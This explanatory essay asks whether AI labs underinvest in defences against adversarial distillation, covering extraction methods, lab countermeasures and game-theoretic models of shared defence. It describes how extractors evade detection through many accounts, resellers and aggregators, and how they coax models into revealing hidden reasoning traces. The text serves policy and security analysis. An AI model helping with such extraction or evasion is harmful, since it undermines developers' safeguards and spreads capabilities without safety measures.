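# Will AI labs underinvest in defending their models against capability extraction?

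## What capability extraction is and who defends against it

Capability extraction means obtaining an AI model's abilities by collecting its outputs through access that any customer can buy, without stealing the model itself. Several companies sell access to strong models, so a rival shut out by one can try another, and weak defences at one lab may undo the others' efforts. This raises the question of whether labs will invest too little in defence.

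### How a student model learns from a teacher

The main form of capability extraction is adversarial distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model without permission. Distillation itself is a standard technique. A developer sends many prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a second model, the student, on the prompts and answers. Training adjusts the student's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) to make the teacher's answer to each prompt more likely. With many well-chosen examples, the student can improve at the whole type of task, including problems the teacher was never given.

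Google researchers developed an early form of the method in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. With language models, the method is now often used to generate training data. The Washington think tank CNAS notes in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that the developer of a weaker model can also use a strong one to remove errors from existing data and to grade the weaker model's attempts at a problem. Ordinary software can check a sum, so grading needs a strong model only when correctness is harder to judge, as in deciding whether a large program still works after being rewritten in another programming language.

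Many models also write text while they work towards an answer. This reasoning trace is especially valuable to a copier because the student model can learn to imitate the way problems are solved as well as the solutions. In OpenAI's tests on coding and defensive security tasks, students trained on exact traces did better than students trained on high-level summaries, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's work.

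Labs have responded by hiding the traces or showing customers only a summary, but this gives only limited protection. In *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), students trained on the summaries that commercial models display still gained some ability. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that approximate traces can work as well for a copier as the exact hidden ones, provided the copier then trains the student by rewarded trial and error.

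The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, described the common approaches to extraction in its February 2026 issue brief, *Adversarial Distillation*. Someone copying a model can ask it for worked steps on hard problems, ask it to criticise and improve a line of reasoning, or ask it to grade a piece of work and explain the marking. All of these requests have honest uses; a university that marks programming exercises with a model, for example, also wants the marks explained. The Forum concludes that detecting adversarial distillation is a significant technical challenge, and much of the cost of defence comes from the overlap between honest and adversarial requests.

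Permission separates acceptable distillation from adversarial distillation. Google makes its small, fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models into their own versions. The Forum counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or under the permissive licence of an open model. Academic work falls between the two. Some prominent early research on reasoning models built on Gemini, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* in the newsletter Interconnects, and Toner reports that most people in the field accept such work as long as the researchers do not aim to compete commercially.

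Definitions of the adversarial kind differ on whose extraction counts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* applies the term to any systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another. CNAS reserves it for extraction on behalf of foreign adversaries, which suits a paper about American policy towards China. But a lab also loses its lead when a domestic competitor copies its model, so the broader definition is better for studying labs' incentives.

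### Why extraction is different from stealing the weights

A model's weights are stored in a file, which Toner puts at several terabytes for today's leading models. Someone who steals that file can run the model or build on it without the research team, the months of work and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into making it. An extractor instead gets a separate model that resembles the original mainly in the areas the extractor asked about, and still needs chips, staff and a training process to make it. Toner told the senators that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of that process, but not take a whole model.

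Extractors also gain access differently from thieves, who have to break into a network or recruit an insider. An extractor opens an account, or thousands of them. After one of the campaigns that labs reported between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI stressed that the operators had not broken any encryption or entered any database. They had manipulated the model into reproducing reasoning that the company meant to keep hidden. CNAS concludes that the money labs have spent on guarding their weights, through network security and programmes against insider threats, does not stop extraction. Because an extractor looks like a customer, any defence has to operate on the traffic that brings in revenue.

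### Who is in a position to defend

CNAS sorts the signs of extraction into four groups: what the user asks for in prompts, who holds the account and pays for it, where on the internet the requests come from, and how the account is used over time. Which of these signs a company can see depends on its place in the chain between model and user.

A lab sees nearly all of them when customers connect directly to its own service. It also has a motive to look, since its business depends on having better models than its competitors. CNAS judges that a lab loses more by helping a competitor than it earns from the extractor's fees.

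Much of the traffic to labs' models goes through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, which resell access on their own platforms. The platform sees all of this traffic, while the lab may see little or none of it. Amazon, for instance, promises customers that it will not pass their inputs and outputs to the companies whose models it hosts. The platforms also have less reason than the labs to defend against extraction, because they earn money from whichever model their customers prefer. The big platforms even host models from some of the Chinese developers whom American labs accuse of extraction.

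Aggregators such as OpenRouter give software developers one connection to many companies' models. They can forward requests under their own credentials, so the lab sees the aggregator instead of the customer, and they spread one customer's requests over several hosts, so no host sees the whole pattern. Aggregators earn more when they handle more requests, but they cannot do business without access to the labs' models, which CNAS considers a concrete reason for them to cooperate if the labs ask. Free software can do the same routing on a user's own machine, in which case the labs have no intermediary to ask.

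Finally, unauthorised resellers, known in the trade as transfer stations, sell access to users in places where the labs do not offer it, and mix everyone's requests together. Some could easily identify an extractor, but their customers are paying for concealment. One reseller, CloseAI, lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary operating expenses.

CNAS infers these motives from business models and has not measured how hard each party tries to prevent extraction. The inference is plausible, though, and it means a lab can guard its own service well and still have its model's capabilities extracted through a partner's.

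### What the defences are, and what they cost honest customers

Defence effort is the money a lab spends, and the customer convenience it gives up, to make extraction harder. The lost convenience is easy to overlook and may well be the larger part.

Verifying accounts is the most straightforward measure. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudulent users most often used those routes. These customers also have the least patience for paperwork, and are often the ones a lab most wants to attract.

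Detecting coordinated use requires looking for patterns across accounts, because a single request for careful data analysis with complete reasoning looks ordinary. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts that share payment details and timing send endless variations of it. Anthropic trains classifiers (programs that sort traffic into suspicious and ordinary) to find such patterns. But a large firm testing a product can look similar, and Toner warned the Senate that many of the steps labs might take against extraction would probably flag legitimate activity too.

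A lab can also hide or alter what the model puts out. OpenAI's service now discards the model's earlier reasoning when a user edits a previous message, and it checks for leaked reasoning in the instructions the model sends to outside tools. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it. When a model runs a long task on its own, its reasoning often gives the first sign that something has gone wrong, and without it a faulty process runs longer before anyone notices. This objection is stronger for companies that let models act unsupervised than for people asking a chatbot simple questions.

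Altering the visible output involves a more general trade-off, according to Allouah and colleagues, because the features that make an answer useful to a customer also make it useful as a training example. The alterations they studied took extra computing time, and some made the reasoning noticeably worse to read. In September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI advised labs to go further by degrading answers for suspected accounts without telling the account holders, since a copier who knew of the downgrade would work around it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that honest heavy users may now wonder whether they are getting the worse version.

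Labs have not always chosen this kind of secrecy. In June 2026 the software developer Willison (2026) quoted a statement in which Anthropic described its measures against distillation attempts as visible to users. In the same statement, Anthropic announced measures for a related purpose that would be invisible to users. These would weaken the model's help with building competing models, and Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

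Banning accounts is the last resort. OpenAI banned accounts after the campaign it disclosed in September 2026, and tightened its sign-up controls and network monitoring at the same time, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). A ban does little harm to an extractor with spare accounts, but a wrongly banned business loses a service it may have built its products on.

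So honest customers bear much of the burden of each of these measures, and they can leave. A lab that checks identities strictly and hides its models' reasoning traces has to compete with labs that do neither.

### Why extraction from one lab affects the others

If an extractor learns an ability from one lab's model, every lab faces a stronger rival. CNAS notes that the ability can also spread, because once one Chinese developer has absorbed it, other Chinese developers can freely distil from that developer's model without using the original.

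Extraction probably gives the rival a real boost, but its size is uncertain. The American agencies called extraction the "critical core" of the accused companies' development strategy. Toner, testifying some months earlier on public information alone, thought it was unlikely to be even the primary reason that Chinese labs keep up. Measuring the effect cleanly would require training the same model twice, with and without the extracted data, and CNAS concedes that outsiders have neither the data nor the money to do that.

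The other harm extends beyond the labs. Developers of the strongest models train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with building biological weapons, and the Forum warns that a copier can reproduce the abilities without the safety measures. One reason is that some safeguards, such as programs that screen a model's outputs, are separate from the model, so a copier cannot reproduce them by collecting its answers. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether refusals and other trained behaviors carry over to the copy.

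*DART* (2026) found that a student model distilled to judge when demographic groups warrant different treatment learned the teacher's reasoning but not the restraint that kept the teacher's outputs safe. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) showed that distillation on entirely harmless tasks can weaken safe behaviour the student already had. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found mixed results. Distilled models gave stereotyped answers to ordinary prompts about twice as often as comparison models (10.5 against 4.9 per cent), but in one test of attempts to draw out private information, they leaked it about half as often.

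*DART* then audited and repaired the student, which ended up both more accurate and less toxic than the baseline model. A copier who cares about safety can evidently restore much of it. Anthropic's claims have moved in this direction. In February 2026 the company wrote that copied models were unlikely to retain safeguards. By October, its complaint in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) was that distillation lets developers copy abilities without creating equally strong safeguards. The later claim is easier to defend because it attributes the danger to what the copier fails to do after copying.

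### Public goods and free riding

When heavy snow falls on a private lane with ten houses, somebody has to pay for a plough. The cleared lane is a public good for the ten households, meaning that everyone in the group benefits whether or not they helped pay for it. A household that uses the lane without paying is free riding. Even if every household wants the snow gone, each may expect the others to deal with it, and the plough may come late or not at all.

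Some of the benefits of defending against extraction go to people other than the lab that does it. When one lab permanently blocks an extractor, its competitors avoid a stronger rival and the public avoids a capable model with poor safeguards, but the lab that acted loses sales and annoys customers. Other labs also benefit from what one lab learns about attacks. OpenAI said that the flaw exploited in the July 2026 campaign, which it disclosed that September, also existed in other companies' models. It passed information about the incident to groups including the Frontier Model Forum, so other labs could learn from a discovery they had not paid for.

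The comparison is imperfect, because a lab also defends itself. Its wish to keep its lead may lead it to invest a good deal in defence, even if it ignores the benefit to everyone else. The worry is about the additional protection that would be worth its cost to everyone together but not to the lab that has to provide it. How much of this protection there is depends on whether the group's safety is determined by its weakest member, its strongest, or the sum of all their efforts.

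## How economists model shared defence: weakest link, best shot and total effort

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer argued that contributions can combine in other ways. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells Hirshleifer's best-known example, a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each landowner builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everyone, so the extra height of the other dykes is wasted.

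Anarchia follows the weakest-link rule, under which a group is as well protected as its least protected member. Under the best-shot rule, protection depends on the largest single effort, and under the total-effort rule, it depends on the sum of all efforts. Varian's 2004 book chapter, *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the three rules with a city under attack. The strength of a wall may depend on the combined labour of its builders (total effort). If the wall is uneven, its lowest point matters most (weakest link), and if the city has several walls, only the highest one matters (best shot). The chapter is about computer systems, whose reliability depends on the work of many programmers and administrators.

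### Three labs with different stakes

In Varian's model, each agent i chooses an effort xᵢ, which costs cᵢ per unit, and receives a value vᵢ if the system holds. The chance that it holds is P(F), where F is the minimum, the maximum or the sum of everyone's efforts. The agent's expected payoff is therefore

vᵢP(F) − cᵢxᵢ.

More effort always raises P, but each further unit raises it by less.

For AI labs, x is defence effort and v is what a lab stands to lose if an extractor succeeds. To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose a large lab has 10 at stake, a medium lab 5 and a small lab 2, and a unit of effort costs each of them 1. Let P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), so that extraction is certain if no lab makes any effort, and every additional 0.69 units of effort halve the chance of extraction.

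A lab defending only itself would add effort until the benefit of another unit, v·e^(−x), fell to its cost of 1. It would stop at x = ln v, the natural logarithm of its stake. The large lab would choose 2.30 units and be 90 per cent protected, the medium lab 1.61 units and 80 per cent, and the small lab 0.69 units and 50 per cent.

Labs underinvest if their effort in a Nash equilibrium is below the social optimum. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no lab gains by changing its own choice alone, and it is the usual prediction for labs that act separately. The social optimum is the set of efforts that gives the labs the highest combined payoff.

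### The weakest-link rule

When everyone's protection depends on the lowest effort, no lab gains by doing more than the least careful one. Each lab will match the others, but only up to the level it would choose for itself. The small lab stops at 0.69, so every common level of effort from 0 to 0.69 is an equilibrium. All three labs prefer 0.69, which gives them 50 per cent protection. Varian concludes more generally that the agent with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the reliability of the system.

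The optimum takes into account the benefits and costs to all three labs. Raising the common level x has a marginal cost of 3 and a marginal benefit of 17·e^(−x), where 17 is the sum of the labs' stakes. These are equal at x = ln(17/3), or about 1.73 units for each lab, which gives 82 per cent protection.

The small lab makes little effort because it has less to lose and ignores the harm this does to the others. It isn't free riding here, because the others' efforts give it no protection beyond what its own effort provides. Moving to the optimum would cut its payoff from 0.31 to −0.09, a loss of 0.39. The medium lab would gain 0.58 and the large lab 2.19, so the large lab could pay the small one to comply and still come out well ahead.

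*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a short correction to a diagram in the 1983 paper, describes the same conflict between two people. Both gain from doing more together until they reach the level that the less keen of them wants. Beyond that level, one can gain only at the other's expense, and the efficient point lies in this range. Goodwill alone is therefore unlikely to take a group to the efficient point, even when its members trust each other completely.

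The payment has to depend on the small lab's effort, because in Varian's model a lab's preferred effort does not change with its wealth. A gift of cash would leave the small lab at 0.69 units. If the large lab instead offered to cover 60 per cent of the small lab's costs, the small lab would want 1.61 units, the same as the medium lab, and protection could rise to 80 per cent. The subsidy would cost the large lab 0.97 and bring it 2.08. The medium lab would also gain, without paying any of the subsidy. In an industry with many middling labs and no large one, each might try to free ride by waiting for another to offer the subsidy.

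A new entrant can greatly reduce protection under this rule. If a fourth lab with only 1 at stake joins, the best equilibrium falls from 50 per cent protection to none, because even the newcomer's first bit of effort would cost it as much as it gained. Varian generalises this result. If agents differ in their costs, a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom effort is very expensive, so reliability falls as the group grows under the weakest-link rule. Under total effort, reliability rises with group size because a larger group is also more likely to include someone who can do the work cheaply.

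### The total-effort rule

If the efforts add up, the large lab wants a total of 2.30 units and supplies all of it. The other two want less than that, so they contribute nothing. Protection is 90 per cent, against an optimum of 94 per cent, which takes 2.83 units in total. This is ordinary free riding, but the group loses little from it in this example because the large lab has 10 of the 17 at stake and so takes most of the benefit into account.

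Varian adds that the agent who does the work may not be the one who can do it at the lowest cost. Suppose the medium lab could defend at a cost of 0.6 per unit while the large lab still paid 1. The large lab would still supply all the effort because its ratio of benefit to cost would be higher, at 10 against 8.3, even though the medium lab could do the same work for 40 per cent less.

The order in which labs commit also matters. If the large lab could credibly announce that it would do nothing, the medium lab would supply 1.61 units in its own interest. Protection would fall to 80 per cent, and the large lab's payoff would rise from 6.70 to 8. Varian shows that under total effort, moving in sequence never produces more reliability than moving at the same time, and often produces less. When agents do move in sequence, security is highest if the agent with the lower ratio of benefit to cost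 moves first, because it will do nothing and the other agent will then supply the full effort.

### The best-shot rule

Under best shot, the agent with the highest ratio of benefit to cost may do everything, as under total effort, but there is also an equilibrium in which the medium lab does. The draft of Varian's chapter omits this second equilibrium and treats the two cases as equivalent. Suppose the medium lab supplies 1.61 units and the others nothing. The large lab is then 80 per cent protected without any effort of its own, which is worth 8 to it. Since only the greatest effort counts, its best alternative is to supply the full 2.30 units itself, for a payoff of 6.70, so it stays out. Under total effort, it would have added only the missing 0.69 units, and the medium lab would then have cut back.

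The small lab cannot be the only defender in equilibrium. If it alone provided its 0.69 units, the large lab would get a payoff of 5 with no effort, but it could get 6.70 by defending itself. More generally, Cornes and Hartley (2007) prove in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* that best shot has one equilibrium for each player whose preferred effort is high enough to keep all the others from contributing.

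So the large and medium labs each have a reason to wait for the other. In *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) consider identical players who choose at the same time and reason alike. Each player wants to protect the group when nobody does, and to stop when everyone does. They conclude that the game has no equilibrium with protection, but that holds only if all the players must choose alike. If one player pays for protection and the rest don't, nobody wants to change, so that is an equilibrium.

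A second capable defender can therefore make the group less safe. Protection is 90 per cent with the large lab alone, but may fall to 80 per cent when there is also a medium lab. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, similarly concludes that extra layers of backup can make systems run by people less reliable because of free riding.

A transfer of money can sometimes settle who pays for a public good. Cornes and Hartley give an example with two players who each have an income of 8 and whose payoff is the money they keep multiplied by the amount of the public good. If one of them supplies 4 units alone, the payer gets 16 and the free rider gets 32. But if the player who expects to pay first gives 4 units of income to the other, the richer player becomes the only possible payer, supplies 6 units and gets 36, while the giver gets 24. Both do better than they would have without the transfer.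 This result depends on richer players wanting more of the public good, an effect that Varian's model leaves out and that may not be strong among labs that can already afford the defences they want.

### Equal stakes and the problem of trust

Hirshleifer concluded in 1983 that groups underprovide least under the weakest-link rule, more under simple summation and most under best shot. The opposite holds for the three labs because their stakes are so unequal. The table compares them with three labs that have the same total stake, split evenly at 5.67 each. "Value lost" is the labs' combined payoff at the optimum minus their combined payoff in equilibrium. The weakest-link figures assume that the labs reach their best equilibrium.

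| Rule | Stakes of 10, 5 and 2: protection reached (optimum) | Value lost | Equal stakes: protection reached (optimum) | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 50% (82%) | 2.38 | 82% (82%) | 0 |
| Total effort | 90% (94%) | 0.17 | 82% (94%) | 0.90 |
| Best shot | 90% or 80% (94%) | 0.17 or 1.18 | 82% (94%) | 0.90 |

Under the weakest-link rule, identical labs can reach the optimum without outside help. Varian proves this for any number of identical agents. A lab that cuts its effort lowers its own protection by the full amount, and no other lab can make up the difference, so it gains nothing by leaving the work to others. Hirshleifer used this reasoning to explain why people so often behave unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their part.

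But equal labs can also get stuck at any lower level, including zero. Brooks reproduces a simple game from a textbook by Jack and David Hirshleifer. Two players each receive 2 if both contribute, and contributing costs 1. If both contribute, each gains 1 and would lose that gain by stopping. If neither contributes, each has 0, and a player who started alone would lose 1. The textbook calls it sensible for both to contribute, which is true as long as each expects the other to.

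Even small doubts about the other labs can greatly reduce a lab's best effort. Suppose one of the three equal labs thinks each of the other two will either make the full effort of 1.73 or do nothing. If it gives each an 80 per cent chance of making the effort, the chance that both will is 64 per cent, and its own best effort drops to 1.29. If it gives each a 40 per cent chance, its best effort is zero. The other labs can reason the same way, so a lab also has to worry about how much the others trust it.

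Grossklags and colleagues point out that the problem grows with the size of the group. If each member has a 5 per cent chance of doing nothing, the chance that at least one does nothing is 14 per cent in a group of three and 92 per cent in a group of fifty. There are only a few frontier labs, which helps, but the resellers and cloud platforms that handle their traffic add to the group.

Varian's remedy is to let the agents move in turn, each seeing what the earlier ones have done. The leader knows that the others will match its effort, up to the level they want themselves, so it chooses the effort level of the best equilibrium. Equal labs could therefore solve most of the problem by making their defences visible to each other, but unequal labs would reach only the small lab's level of 0.69. People in experimental games often fail to find the best equilibrium when they cannot see each other's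 choices, so the assumption that groups reach it unaided is doubtful.

The optimum in these calculations counts only the labs' own stakes. If a copied model without good safeguards also endangers the public, the right level of effort is higher. If the public's stake were 17, equal to the three labs' combined, the optimum under the weakest-link rule would rise from 82 to 91 per cent. Even equal labs that trusted each other would fall short of that.

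### Why a standard of care works where strict liability fails

Courts can change these incentives by making someone pay when the system fails. Under total effort, Varian proposes fining the agent who can defend most cheaply the amount that the failure costs everyone else. In the example, the large lab would pay 7 whenever extraction succeeded. Its total loss would then be 17, so it would choose 2.83 units, the optimum. The result is the same if the money goes to the other labs as compensation. Those labs would then have no reason to defend themselves, but under total effort the optimum needs only one lab to make an effort.

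Under the weakest-link rule, the same arrangement leaves every lab unprotected. If the large lab must compensate the others for every failure, however careful it was (strict liability), the small lab gets its 2 whether the system holds or fails. Its payoff is 2 − x, so it does nothing, and the lowest effort sets the protection for everyone.

Varian therefore turns to negligence. A court sets a standard of due care, and a lab that meets it owes nothing if the system fails. One that falls short pays for the others' losses. Let the standard be the optimum of 1.73 units, and suppose that the large and medium labs meet it. If the small lab chose a lower effort x, its payoff would be

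2P(x) − 15(1 − P(x)) − x,

because a failure would cost the other labs 15. An extra unit of effort is now worth 17·e^(−x) to the small lab, which is at least 3 anywhere below the standard, and costs it only 1. So it keeps raising its effort until it reaches 1.73, where the liability disappears. Beyond that point it has no reason to go on, since the others are doing no more.

Varian notes that other equilibria remain, and that the legal standard is also useful as a focal point, an outcome that everyone expects everyone else to choose. A standard could therefore help labs with equal stakes, which need only a reason to trust each other, as well as labs with unequal stakes, which need an added incentive.

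A liability standard has its own difficulties, though. The small lab gains nothing from complying, and ends up slightly worse off than if it had nothing at stake. Liability also does little to deter a lab that can't pay for the losses it causes. And the court has to know what the labs stand to lose and what their defences cost. If it set the standard at 3 units by mistake, all three labs would still comply, because being liable would cost them more than the excess effort. In this example, their combined payoff would be 7.15 instead of 8.80, which is still better than the 6.42 they get without a standard.

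### When the weakest link is not quite everything

Real defences seldom depend on the weakest member alone. Economists call a public good "weaker-link" when low efforts matter most but high ones still help a little. Hirshleifer suggested ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and giving the smaller ones more weight. Cornes and Hartley use a formula with a single adjustable number, ρ:

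F = (x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ).

F is the ordinary sum of the efforts when ρ = 1. It approaches the smallest effort as ρ becomes very negative and the largest as ρ becomes very large.

Cornes and Hartley prove that, under some standard assumptions about players' preferences, a weaker-link good has only one equilibrium, whereas a weakest-link good has a long range of them. This removes the problem of choosing among equilibria. But as ρ falls and the good approaches a true weakest link, the single equilibrium does not approach the best one in the weakest-link range. In one of their examples, each player has an income of 12, and everyone contributes 6 in the best weakest-link equilibrium. In the weaker-link equilibrium, each player's contribution tends towards 4 with two players, 3 with three and 1 with eleven.

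The reason is that even a little overlap between efforts brings free riding back. If three labs make the same effort and the rule is close to the minimum but not exactly it, each accounts for a third of the result. A lab that cuts its effort slightly loses only a third of what it would lose under the exact rule, and the other two bear the rest. In Varian's model with three equal labs, effort would settle at 0.64 instead of 1.73, and protection at 47 per cent instead of 82. So the encouraging result about identical agents holds only if no lab's extra effort can make up for any of another's neglect.

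### When labs do not know each other's costs

A lab knows roughly what stricter identity checks would cost it in lost customers, but can only guess what they would cost a competitor. Barbieri and Malueg's preliminary draft *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link"* (2011) studies the weakest-link rule when each player knows only its own cost. Extra effort is worthwhile only if everyone else turns out to be doing at least as much, so a player weights the benefit of its effort by the chance that all the others have costs no higher than its own. As a result, every player except one with the highest possible cost does less than it would if it were sure the others would match it.

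One of their examples shows how severe this can be. A public good provided at level G has a benefit of G − G²/2, and players' costs lie between 0 and 1, with low costs more likely than high ones. A player with a cost of 0.25 would like a level of 0.75 but contributes only 0.5 when it faces one partner of unknown cost. Two players reach an average level of 0.33, compared with 0.5 if they knew each other's costs. With a third player who has the same range of costs, nobody contributes anything, although three fully informed players would still average 0.4.

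If one of two players is likely to have higher costs, both reduce their efforts. A lab that believes its competitor can't afford strict checks therefore has less reason to adopt them itself.

Players can solve the problem by talking, but only if they can be precise about their costs. Barbieri and Malueg show that when players can tell each other their exact costs before they choose, honesty is an equilibrium, and everyone contributes the amount that the player with the highest cost prefers. A player gains nothing by understating its cost, because the others may do more but the lowest effort is still its own. Overstating its cost leaves the group with less protection than the player wants.

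Vague messages don't work. If players can say only whether their costs are likely to be high or low, each has a reason to say "low" to encourage the other to do more, so neither believes the other. A lab's general assurance that it takes extraction seriously is a message of this kind.

### When members can protect themselves

Brooks objects to the weakest-link story, beginning with its founding example. A landowner on Anarchia who wants better protection can build a dyke around their property, including the side that faces the neighbour. This takes three stretches of dyke instead of two, but the neighbour's carelessness no longer matters. Wartime convoys, another standard example, moved at the speed of the slowest ship, but a ship with engine trouble could be left behind, and the *Queen Mary* crossed most of the Atlantic alone, relying on its speed to avoid submarines. Brooks concludes that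 few real cases fit the strict model, and that where people can protect themselves separately, the benefit of acting together comes partly from sharing costs. On Anarchia, one dyke around the island would be cheaper than two that overlap.

A joint defence can also suffer when players have the option of limiting their own losses instead. Grossklags and colleagues let each player divide its spending between protection, which the whole group shares, and self-insurance, which reduces only the player's own loss. Computer users, for example, can self-insure by keeping backups. A lab might do something similar by releasing new models so fast that copies of the old ones soon lose their value.

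Suppose the expected loss is 10, full protection costs 4 and full insurance costs 6. Under the weakest-link rule, shared protection is the better choice only if the least careful player provides at least two-thirds of full protection. Below that, everyone prefers to insure instead, even though full protection by all would cost each player 4 instead of 6.

In all these models, a breach anywhere harms every member of the group. Grossklags and colleagues also study an attacker who strikes only the least protected player, so a player can escape harm by being slightly better defended than its neighbours.

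## Which model fits extraction when the attacker can choose among labs

A distiller (a company that trains a student model on another developer's outputs) is more like an attacker who strikes only the least protected player than like the sea around Anarchia, because it can choose among labs. It compares how much the student could learn from each lab's model with the difficulty of collecting that model's answers, and targets the lab with the best tradeoff.

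The best-shot rule fits a distiller like this poorly, because if one lab blocked every distiller, the other labs' answers would be as easy to collect as before. Total effort has a similar weakness, because a distiller may need only one source, and strict checks at one lab do not make up for lax ones at another. The weakest-link rule comes closest, but it needs to be corrected for the fact that some models are more worth copying than others.

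### A distiller that picks the best source

The following model is only an illustration with invented numbers. A distiller that copies lab i gains the quality of that lab's model, qᵢ, minus the cost that the lab's defences impose on the distiller, dᵢ. It can pick any lab, so its gain is

G = max(qᵢ − dᵢ).

For simplicity, assume that each unit of d also costs the lab one unit. Treating defence as a cost to the attacker has some support in the technical literature. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) measures an attacker's strength by how many requests it can send and how many different prompts it has, and represents system-level defences as limits on both.

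Suppose lab A's model has a quality of 10, B's 9 and C's 6. Holding the distiller's gain to 5 takes defences of 5 at A, 4 at B and 1 at C. C defends far less than the others but isn't the weak link, because the distiller would gain 5 from any of the three labs. If B then cuts its defences to 1, the distiller goes to B and gains 8, and A can't reduce that gain by strengthening its own defences.

A would more likely cut them. If A cares only about how strong the distiller becomes, 2 units of defence are enough to make its model no more attractive to the distiller than B's, and the other 3 units are wasted. C can stop defending its model. A lapse of 3 units by B therefore reduces the group's total from 10 units to 3.

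| Situation | Defences of A, B and C | Distiller's gain |
|---|---|---|
| All three hold the gain to 5 | 5, 4, 1 | 5 |
| B drops to 1 | 5, 1, 1 | 8 |
| A and C cut back in response | 2, 1, 0 | 8 |
| A free model of quality 6 appears | 4, 3, 0 | 6 |

Protection also gets more expensive in steps. If no lab defends its model, the distiller copies A and gains 10. A can reduce that gain to 9 on its own by spending 1. Reducing it from 9 to 6 requires both A and B to spend, so each unit of reduction costs twice as much, and below 6 all three labs have to spend. A can therefore protect its lead over B by itself, and it depends on other labs only to protect the abilities that they also sell.

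Defending a model gets harder with each additional place an attacker can buy access to it, including cloud platforms and resellers. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) models a defender who must hold every point against an attacker who needs to breach only one. The attacker puts its whole budget on a single point picked at random, and the defender fares as if the attacker's budget were multiplied by the number of points. With three points, the defender needs three times the attacker's budget just to reduce the chance of a breach to 50%. Three labs that pooled their budgets and acted as one would be in this position, and labs that act separately are unlikely to do better.

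### The floor set by open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. If one of these open-weight models has a quality of 6, the distiller can use it without an account, so the distiller's gain cannot fall below 6. C's defences then become pointless, and A and B have no reason to raise theirs beyond 4 and 3, because stricter defences would only send the distiller to the open-weight model.

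Subtracting 6 throughout gives the same result and avoids calling this a gain from extraction, which may seem odd because the distiller takes nothing from a lab. The distiller then starts with the free model, while A sells the next four steps above it and B sells the next three.

Those steps are now fairly small. In June 2026 the developer Andrew Marble wrote in *There is minimal downside to switching to open models* that open models were only a few months behind the leaders. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months. The floor is lower for some abilities, though. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. Defending that ability therefore gains more time than defending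 general competence.

Extraction can also raise the floor. If a distiller builds a student of quality 7 and publishes the weights, every other developer has a free model of that quality, and A and B have no reason to keep their defences above 3 and 2. A developer that publishes its weights also has no reason to protect them from copying. *Weakest Target Security Games with Heterogeneous Agents* (2011) describes a related problem in which a single member with little to lose can create perverse incentives and very ineffective defence across a whole group.

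### Where the other rules do apply

Labs are good at different things, which a single scale of quality doesn't capture. Suppose only A's model can find a certain kind of flaw in chip designs. A distiller that wants this ability cannot get it from B, so whether it leaks depends only on A's defences, and A loses most if it does. Guarding it is then largely a private good, meaning that the benefit goes mainly to the lab that provides it. The other labs benefit a little, but A has enough reason to act without them.

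On this reasoning, underinvestment in protection should be smallest for a lab's newest abilities and grow as competitors catch up. Distillers seem to treat several labs as usable sources. Anthropic wrote in October 2026 that the Chinese developer Zhipu had distilled the cyber abilities of more than one leading American model.

Detection, unlike blocking, follows the best-shot rule. Labs can share indicators, which are technical signs of an attack, such as a network address or a payment pattern, that others can check for. If one lab finds a campaign and shares its indicators, every lab knows as much as the best investigator among them. The risk is that each capable lab waits for another to investigate. Acting on the warning follows the weakest-link rule again, because the distiller can keep using any lab that receives the indicators but leaves the accounts open.

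Some campaigns may be detectable only when several labs pool their data. Suppose a distiller runs 300 accounts at each of three labs, and linked accounts stand out from ordinary customers only in clusters of 500 or more. No lab can detect the campaign alone, but any two can by pooling their records. Each lab's records add to the total, so the total-effort rule applies. Once two labs have pooled their records, the third can free ride by keeping its own private and still benefiting from the warning.

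Limits on volume can add up in the same way. If a distiller needs 10 million answers and each of three labs lets it collect at most 4 million, it has to use all three. If one lab then cuts its limit to 1 million, the distiller can get at most 9 million, which is too few. So the rule that fits depends partly on how much data a distiller needs. The weakest-link rule fits when it can get everything from one lab, and the total-effort rule fits when it needs more than any single lab will provide.

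### Interdependent security predicts too little defence

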